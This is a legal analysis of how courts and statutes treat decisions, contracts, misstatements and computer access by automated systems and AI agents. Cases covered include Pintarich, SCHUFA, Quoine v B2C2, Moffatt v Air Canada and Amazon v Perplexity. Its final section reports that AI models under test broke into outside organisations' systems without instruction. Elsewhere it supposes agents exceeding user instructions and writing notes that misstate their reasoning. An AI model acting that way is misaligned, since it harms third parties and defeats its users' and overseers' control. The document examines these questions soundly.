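British taxpayers have used a similar test against the tax authority. Section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970 allows an authorised officer to impose a penalty at the amount that is correct "in his opinion". In 2017, a company called Khan Properties appealed against its penalty for filing a tax return late. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) had sent the notice from "CT Services", without an officer's name.

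According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the judge held that the law required a "flesh and blood human being" to assess the penalty. *Computer not permitted to issue penalties* explains that a computer could carry out the officer's instructions, but the officer had to decide first. An extract from HMRC's manual showed that its system issued these penalties automatically.

In *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), the company won its First-tier Tribunal case against three penalties totalling £1,750. A judge had directed HMRC to name the officer who imposed them. After more than two months, HMRC replied that it could not name anyone because its computers had issued the penalties automatically.

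Khan Properties and Expion benefited because no official had reached a conclusion, while Pintarich lost for the same reason. The mental-process test favours whoever would be better off without a decision, whether that is the citizen or the state. The test had a firmer basis in the British cases, where the statute referred to an officer's opinion.

Parliament responded with a deeming rule, section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020*. It allows HMRC to do anything that tax law allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect. The section applies as if it had always been in force, except for taxpayers who had already won on this point before 11 March 2020.

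In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), Marano faced several penalties for not filing a tax return on time, including one of £574,422. HMRC had not explained how any officer was involved in sending him the notice to file or the penalties. The tribunal would have allowed his appeal under the old law, but held that section 103 made proof of an officer's involvement unnecessary. The Court of Appeal agreed.

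Lady Justice Asplin added that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, and that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". The court expressly left open whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. Her remark has little support in the section's wording, which covers "anything capable of being done by an officer". It makes more sense as a description of the problem Parliament had in mind, which was routine notices produced under rules written by people. An AI system that judged whether a taxpayer had a reasonable excuse would be doing something quite different.

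Two decades before *Pintarich*, the British Parliament explicitly described a computer as making decisions. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for its operation.

### The minister's computer

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions under the minister's control, and the minister "is taken to have" made any decision a program makes. The provision dates from 2001, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. If an official certifies that the program was not working correctly, the minister may substitute a decision that is better for the applicant, but has no duty to consider doing so.

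A rule like this gives the applicant a human decision maker to challenge, but it does not settle what a program has decided. Even under such a rule, a court would still have had to determine whether the tax office's letter to Pintarich was a decision about the interest or a badly worded letter about a payment plan. When a statute requires the minister to be satisfied of something, the rule also creates the fiction that the minister was satisfied. This is harmless for a simple condition, such as whether the applicant has paid a fee. It is more troubling for a judgement about someone's character, because the minister would be answering for an opinion that no person had formed.

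Australia's legislative drafters, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, take account of this difference in their *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. The law must also name, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. Departments should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating decisions that involve judgement, such as whether a person is fit to hold a licence. One concern is that a program may apply criteria inflexibly where an official should consider each case on its merits.

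Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, although a royal commission recommended a legal framework in July 2023, when it found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, was unlawful. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, summarised a consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government was still promising to develop a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

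Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation to decide an outcome, and would let humans override the result. An article on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), said the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards. Under a narrower reform that starts on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Corrs' *Automated decision-making* explains. This may help people discover that a program was involved, but it does not make anyone responsible for the result.

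### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all of which require safeguards. The absence of human thought that defeated Pintarich's claim is a condition for Article 22 to apply.

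The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved, which calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

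The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that the word is broad enough to cover acts that affect people in many ways. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the woman significantly, although SCHUFA had not rejected her application.

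The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could not use her right to an explanation of automated decisions against SCHUFA. The bank would owe her an explanation only if its own decision was automated, and even then it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. That gap is a good practical reason to place duties on the company that has the information, but a weaker reason to call the score a decision, because lawmakers could have imposed those duties on credit agencies directly.

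A critique published by Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. If SCHUFA calculated two scores in exactly the same way, and one bank followed its score automatically while another treated its score as a minor factor, SCHUFA would have made a decision only in the first case. That seems odd if a decision is something that happens inside the agency, but less odd on the court's approach, which looks at the effect on the person. However, SCHUFA may not know how much weight each bank gives to its scores, so it may struggle to tell when Article 22 applies.

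### Explanations and token review

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the same court ruled on the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might help. If the credit agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

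A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a version of this problem in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was more than symbolic. For example, it had not adequately explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge.

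The Dutch ruling works as a mental-process test in reverse, because to escape the rules on automated decisions, Uber had to prove that people had really thought about the drivers' cases. *SCHUFA*, decided eight months later, makes token review even less useful for avoiding those rules, because an automated score can count as a decision even when a bank employee makes the final choice. An employee who sees the evidence, has time to examine it and can overrule the software is in a different position from one who gives only token review, even if both approve the same number of cases.

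In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would set out when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would give companies more certainty, but it would weaken the argument that a lender should have a person decide when it could easily do so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the changes. The proposal would not reverse the reasoning in *SCHUFA* about what counts as a decision.

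### Rejected by Workday

In the United States, a dispute about job applications has centered on whether employers delegated screening decisions to a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

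Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers controlled their own hiring. The federal statutes mainly regulate employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley argued that the employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which their own staff would traditionally have done.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the claim to proceed on this theory but rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. She reasoned that Workday's alleged use of AI, rather than a person, to screen applicants did not make its role any smaller. She considered the distinction between software and human decision-makers artificial and warned that drawing it could gut anti-discrimination law.

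The legal agent in this argument was Workday, the company. It allegedly used its software to do the work that employers had delegated to it. Treating the company as the agent avoids the problem that software cannot consent to act for a principal or pay damages. Lin also did not have to find that a program had a mind or reached a conclusion, as the majority in *Pintarich* might have required.

One objection is that the theory could make every software supplier an agent of its customers. Lin answered that the supplier of a spreadsheet or an email program does not take over any part of hiring, even if a recruiter uses the product to sort or reject candidates. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how each employer uses the product. If an employer writes its own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence, the software only applies the employer's choice. If the employer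 lets Workday's system score applicants and reject the lowest, it has delegated much more.

These differences mattered in May 2025, when Lin gave preliminary approval for Mobley's age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had objected that its customers used different features in different ways, but Lin thought the applicants had enough in common at that stage because they all challenged the same alleged system of recommendations. Neither ruling established that the software discriminated. Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. He still needs to show that Workday's tools helped to screen him out.

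## Intention and knowledge in contracts and promises made by software

Derek Mobley can win his case against Workday without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. Contract law seems to require intention, because a contract is an agreement and people normally agree by saying something and meaning it. If one company's software orders parts from another's while the staff of both are asleep, it isn't obvious who agreed.

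Courts in common law countries mostly judge agreement by what each side's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, so doubts about whether software has intentions are less of an obstacle to forming a contract than they look. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. A contract can therefore form without the owner knowing that the customer exists.

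States of mind matter more when one side has made a mistake. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The trainer could get out of the contract if the farmer knew he thought he was being promised old oats, but not if the farmer knew only that he thought the oats were old. This rule depends on what someone knew when the contract was made, and when two programs make a contract, there may be nobody who had any relevant knowledge at the time.

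### An insurance policy issued by a computer

Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque to the local agent of his insurer, State Farm, and told the agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or the time the payment arrived. State Farm's computer, which had not been given either detail, reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., about 44 minutes before the accident.

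State Farm's claims staff learned of the accident on 6 October and doubted that the policy covered it. The notice of reinstatement still went out on 10 October. The company did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that his cover had started at about 1 p.m. on the day of the accident, when its agent received the cheque.

The dispute was about waiver, which under Kansas law meant that someone who knew all the facts had intentionally given up a known right. State Farm argued that it had intended nothing, because the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a computer's processes. It added that the department running the computer had heard about the accident too late to remove the payment.

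In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected both arguments. It treated the company as knowing what any of its responsible departments knew. It also reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions that people give it ("If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault"), and so attributed the errors to State Farm's staff.

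That is a good reason to hold State Farm responsible for an error, but not to find that it acted intentionally. The claims staff knew about the accident and thought Bockhorst probably had no cover, while the computer issued the policy without any information about the accident. The court combined the two into a deliberate choice that no individual had made. Its argument would have been stronger if it had relied mainly on the company's silence, since State Farm knew everything by 10 October and did not correct the notice for more than five weeks.

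The result is the opposite of the one in *Pintarich*, where the tax office was not bound by its computer-generated letter even though Pintarich had borrowed money relying on it. Bockhorst could not have relied on the notice when he drove, because it arrived after his accident. The results differ partly because the tax office was exercising a statutory power, whereas State Farm was free to give up its own rights.

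### Electronic agents that are not legal agents

Nearly every American state has since adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999. Section 14 covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs and other automated means that act without a person reviewing each step. In the version on the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* page, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

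The drafters explained in their commentary that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. But they anticipated programs that could learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define that phrase. On a narrow reading, the condition protects people mainly against strangers who use their accounts. On a broader one, a user could argue that an AI agent's purchase went so far beyond the instructions that it was not the user's act.

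Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency requires consent and also requires the agent to be a legal person, which a program is not. It describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and adds that even a malfunction that neither the designer nor the user foresaw does not turn a program into an agent.

Treating an AI agent as a tool can be harsher on users than agency law would be. Suppose an employer sends a human assistant to buy a printer for no more than $200, and the assistant orders one for $900. The employer can usually refuse to pay, unless the employer gave the shop reason to believe the assistant had wider authority. The shop may then have a claim against the assistant. If an AI agent places the same order and the court treats it as a tool, the user cannot argue that it exceeded its authority, and the shop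 has nobody else to pursue. A court could soften this result by applying the rules on authority anyway, as Frankfurt Kurnit expects.

The rules for online shopping also assume that a person is at the screen. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that a shopper's click on "Purchase" may serve as a signature and as agreement to the seller's terms, if the legal requirements of notice and assent are met. When an AI agent clicks, the model may have processed the terms without any person seeing them. Section 14 prevents the user from escaping the contract on that ground alone, but it does not settle whose notice counts.

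The 1999 Act protects people who make an error when dealing with an electronic agent that gave them no chance to correct it, provided they promptly report the error and return what they received without having benefited from it. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10, for example, may be able to cancel the order. The protection covers only errors made by individuals, so if the shopper's AI agent enters the wrong number, the shopper has to rely on the general law of mistake.

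The United Nations has proposed a more explicit deeming rule. In July 2024, its trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact with or without changes. Under Article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists evidence that may help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

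The user need not have known what the system was doing, and cannot avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected. The rule applies to unpredictable AI systems as well as to conventional programs. It determines whose action it was, and other law settles the consequences. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish what a person knew or intended when a system acted, but left the matter to judges because national laws vary so much.

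### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Judges in Singapore had already faced that problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange there, and a company called B2C2 traded on it using its own software. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that placed orders on the exchange. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine normally accounted for about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers, so the offers gradually ran out.

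By 19 April the shortage was affecting both the exchange's software and B2C2's. The exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically started buying ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software usually worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It now had too little information to do so and used a price that its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

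The two systems made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12. The two traders did not have that many bitcoin in their accounts. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two traders had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known it. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this defence. They held that the traders had not been mistaken about any term of the contracts, since both sets of software had worked as designed. The traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, but that mistake was not enough to invalidate the trades.

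### What the programmer knew, and when

In case they were wrong about that, the majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the software. They did so because the software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what he had programmed it to do.

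The judges examined the period from the programming to the moment of each contract. Some commentators had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The judges answered that a programmer can anticipate a type of mistake and write software to exploit it. Because the period ran to the moment of contract, it also covered anyone who learns of a mistake after the programming and lets the software keep running to profit from it.

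The majority therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. On the trial judge's findings, the answer was no. Boonen had started with a very high number, reduced it to 50 bitcoin and then settled on 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running if the exchange ran out of orders, and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might happen.

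At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority held that the email came too late to show what he knew when the contracts were made. They added that someone who had planned to exploit such a mistake would not have reacted that way.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the case, thought the email was central to it. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. In his view, such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen himself did as soon as he looked into the trades. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and did not think their users had agreed to accept whatever a breakdown produced. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, though a court could refuse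 this if it would harm an innocent third party.

The majority objected that this gave the parties a last look at their contracts, a chance they had given up by choosing to trade through algorithms. The objection is strong for ordinary trading risks, such as a sudden adverse price move, but weaker for a breakdown, because people who trade through programs have not obviously accepted the risk that a forgotten update could multiply a price by 250.

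The majority's test is also very hard to meet. A programmer can nearly always imagine some extraordinary event in which a trader would knowingly pay the fallback price, so it will seldom be true that only a mistaken trader would accept it. A programmer who gives less thought to how the trades might happen can also more easily deny knowing about a mistake. The court could have countered this by setting a low standard for finding that Boonen should have known, but it set a high one, remarking that he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events.

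Mance's approach also has drawbacks. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that this prevented cancellation, but in another case the trades might be much harder to reverse. A mistake is also easy to recognise when the price is 250 times too high. If the price were three times too high in a volatile market, reasonable traders might disagree about whether it was a mistake.

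Article 8, an optional rule in the UN model law, is closer to Mance's approach. It prevents a party from relying on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. The two traders could easily have met the first condition. The second raises the same timing problem, since B2C2 had good reason to know at 6:15 a.m. but perhaps not during the trades. The parties may also agree to exclude Article 8, and the exchange's term on irreversible orders might have done so.

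An exchange can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in advance which trades it will cancel. Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that users had not received enough notice for the statement to become part of their contract. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, the institute and UNCITRAL are working on model terms for businesses because legislation will probably take time.

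### When nobody wrote the rule

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley commented that the case might have been much harder if B2C2's computer had set the price limits itself. AI models make such a case more likely, because developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, rather than writing a rule for each situation.

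Suppose a user tells an AI agent to sell some ether at a good price. The agent finds an almost empty exchange and asks for 10 bitcoin. The model's developers never considered this exchange, and the user had no particular price in mind. A court that asked what the programmer knew would find no relevant knowledge, so it would uphold the contract no matter how obvious the mistake was.

The court's distinction between deterministic and other software does not solve this. Many AI models return the same output for the same input if the operator switches off randomness, yet no programmer chose that output. A simple program that picks a price at random between two limits is not deterministic, but its programmer knows every price it could pick. It mattered more that Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself. The majority's approach therefore resembles a control test, since the majority looked for knowledge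 in the person whose choices fixed the price.

A court could still apply part of the inquiry to an AI agent. It could look at the user's instructions, and an instruction to find pricing errors and buy before the seller notices would be strong evidence that the user intended to exploit mistakes. It could also ask what the user learned while the agent was running. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a similar idea, that a person's state of mind might be evident from a system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation.

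AI agents also create evidence that B2C2's software did not, such as written notes about a purchase. A company's AI agent might find a $390 printer listed at $39, generate a note that the price is probably an error, and order ten. If an employee had written that note, the company would probably count as knowing about the error. A court could treat the agent's note like an unread warning in the company's inbox. This seems fair to a business that could have set the agent to stop and ask, but harsh on a consumer who never reads the agent's notes.

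The note might also be poor evidence of why the agent placed the order, because the text a model produces does not always reflect how it reached its output. And a business could avoid knowing too much by choosing an agent that keeps shorter logs. Mance's test avoids both problems because a court would need to know only the price and the state of the market. The test would work the same way whether a programmer had written the rule or a model had produced the order after training.

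Kingsley Napley also quotes the British judge Lord Briggs, who pointed out that courts have experience in identifying the governing mind of a company. But that mind belongs to one or more human beings, and with an AI agent, perhaps no human being considered the price.

### The airline chatbot

The same questions arise when software makes a false promise to a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied on 17 November and spent months asking for a partial refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used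 "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the submission remarkable and said that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

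The phrase about a separate legal entity was Rivers's interpretation of Air Canada's argument. The airline's own version, which treated the chatbot as an agent, did not help, because a company is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. Air Canada needed the chatbot to be more like an independent travel adviser, with its own legal personality and its own duty to pay, but no law gave the chatbot either of these.

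Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which applies when someone reasonably relies on a careless false statement and loses money as a result. He therefore did not have to find that Air Canada intended to promise a refund, or that anyone there knew what the chatbot had told Moffatt. He did have to find carelessness, but he had little evidence of it because the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. He relied mainly on the conflict between the chatbot's answer and the other page, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

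A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence to a negligence claim if the chatbot gave a rare wrong answer. The customer could then be better off claiming for breach of contract, which does not usually require fault. But the customer would have to show that the chatbot's answer had become a term of the contract. Air Canada said that its terms protected it, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

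Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The result fits that law, but the reason for it is different. In *Bockhorst*, the insurer was responsible because people had given the computer its directions and information. Rivers instead relied on Air Canada having put the chatbot on its website. That reason would apply even if nobody had written or foreseen the answer. Article 7 of the UN model law similarly focuses on the person who uses a system, whether or not they programmed it.

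A company does not have to honour everything its chatbot produces. Moffatt had no reason to doubt an answer that sounded like a normal refund policy. But a customer who tricks a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new car for one dollar knows that the dealer does not mean to sell at that price. The ordinary rule on mistake can deal with this case, because the customer is human and a court can ask what the customer knew.

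As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether users are bound by a purchase their AI agent made against their instructions. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent concerns access to Amazon's website, not whether customers must pay for what the agent buys. One reason for the lack of rulings may be that shops and card companies often refund disputed purchases, and few people would go to court over a small purchase.

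## Intentional access: who breaks in when an AI agent does

Amazon based its lawsuit against Perplexity on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, which dates from 1986. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and it lets some victims sue. A court must therefore find that a person got into the computer, meant to, and had no permission. Before AI agents, the parties in these cases seldom disagreed about who had got in. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) observes that they nearly always fought over permission.

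### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find toilet paper on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser sends the resulting requests to Amazon. In a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, the appeals court concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions. But Amazon exchanges data only with the user's computer.

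Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm, Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal. Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns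 In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that at the hearing in June, one of the court's judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction.

The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. It began with the word "whoever", which covers people and companies but not software. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It then held that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, mean that Perplexity had gained entry. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, the court did not decide whether it had permission.

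Two earlier cases seemed to support different answers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a rival social network liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. Chesney had relied on that decision, but the appeals court replied that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed the company accessed Facebook and had mainly discussed permission. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension did not gain access by passively collecting data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than passively collect data, but Perplexity's servers still did not communicate directly with Amazon's.

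The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users guilty of conspiracy or aiding a crime for asking the Assistant to shop. It applied much the same reasoning to California's computer crime law.

The court limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling covered access under the hacking statutes on the facts before the court. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as tort law (civil wrongs), and whether greater control over the Assistant could amount to entry by the company. On 10 September the court refused to rehear the case, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals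 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

### Which computer sent the request

The court's point about tools is a status test, and it rules out only the Assistant. Perplexity is a company, so it could still count as "whoever" under the statute. The result therefore depends on the finding that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout. But Safari copies saved details, whereas Perplexity's servers determine how to navigate the site. Under a control test, the user would be responsible for the decision to buy toilet paper, and Perplexity for many of the steps leading to checkout. The court gave more weight to which computer communicated with Amazon.

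A good argument for doing so is that the statute punishes entry rather than advice. In the same way, someone who gives a visitor directions over the telephone has not entered the building. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, calls the ruling legally and technically correct. It also welcomes the protection for people who build tools that let others use websites in new ways.

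But the location of the computer cannot be enough to show who broke in. Criminals sometimes secretly take over strangers' computers and send requests through them. The target receives requests only from the strangers' computers, yet the strangers have not broken in. Comet's users differ because they asked for the shopping and used their own accounts. If that is the real reason for the result, where the software runs should not matter much.

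Where an agent runs may matter a great deal after this ruling. Wu points out that AI agents are moving from users' machines to their providers' servers, and cites a version of ChatGPT that works on its own virtual computer. Suppose two customers give the same instructions and permissions and buy the same toilet paper, one through Comet and the other through an agent in a data centre. The data centre communicates directly with Amazon, so Amazon could argue that the second agent's provider accessed its servers. A provider might also avoid liability simply by sending the last message through the customer's laptop.

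Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees the same problem in older cases. In the *Cablevision* case, a court held that customers of a remote video recorder made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and, as Goldman understands the unclear facts, kept helping them use it. He suggests that the difference may be how much a supplier does after handing over the software, but warns that this line is currently invisible and could lead to inconsistent results.

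Wu proposes asking whose task the agent was carrying out. If the agent was following a user's instructions, its provider would normally share that user's permission, but the provider would lose it by using the session for a project of its own. Wu builds on the work of law professor Orin Kerr, who argues in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) that someone with another person's password should count as authorized only while acting as that person's agent. Kerr compares this to an employee who has a key to the boss's house for feeding the pets, which doesn't give the employee permission to hold a party there.

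This is a better test for Comet because the result would be the same wherever the software ran. It is less helpful when an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would have refused. An agent that enters a stranger's account to get its user a better price is still pursuing the user's goal, and the provider may have no goal of its own. The user has no right to enter that account, and so has no permission to share with the provider.

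### What the ruling means for users

If the user is the one who accesses the website, the user becomes the natural defendant. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Comet's customers. They would have a strong defense because their accounts and passwords were valid. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a database in exchange for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy only limited his purpose. Wu argues that a ban on shopping through software similarly limits how people use their access. However, the Court expressly left open whether contracts and policies can ever remove permission, and the Ninth Circuit did not reach that question.

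Contract law is a more realistic risk. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use the Assistant, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had. It may be reluctant to shut out its own customers. Amazon also runs Buy for Me, a service that makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

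The law is harder to apply if the software does something its user never asked for, as in the gym case. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an American user whose own computer sent the requests might be the person who accessed the booking system, but would have a defence if they did not intend the break-in. The software could not commit the crime because it is not a person, and the company that made it might not have accessed anything. There could then be nobody to convict, even though every element of the offence except intent was present.

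### Break-ins during tests

That problem had already arisen on a larger scale. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems during tests. Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler note that the early incidents had materially different causes and none happened in ordinary commercial use.

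No person had told the models to attack these organisations, and no outside customer was using them. If the models were tools, as the Assistant was, the companies that ran the tests would seem to be the ones that accessed the systems. In Amazon's case, Perplexity certainly meant its product to shop on Amazon, and the dispute was over who had accessed the site. For the companies running tests, the harder question is whether they accessed the systems intentionally.

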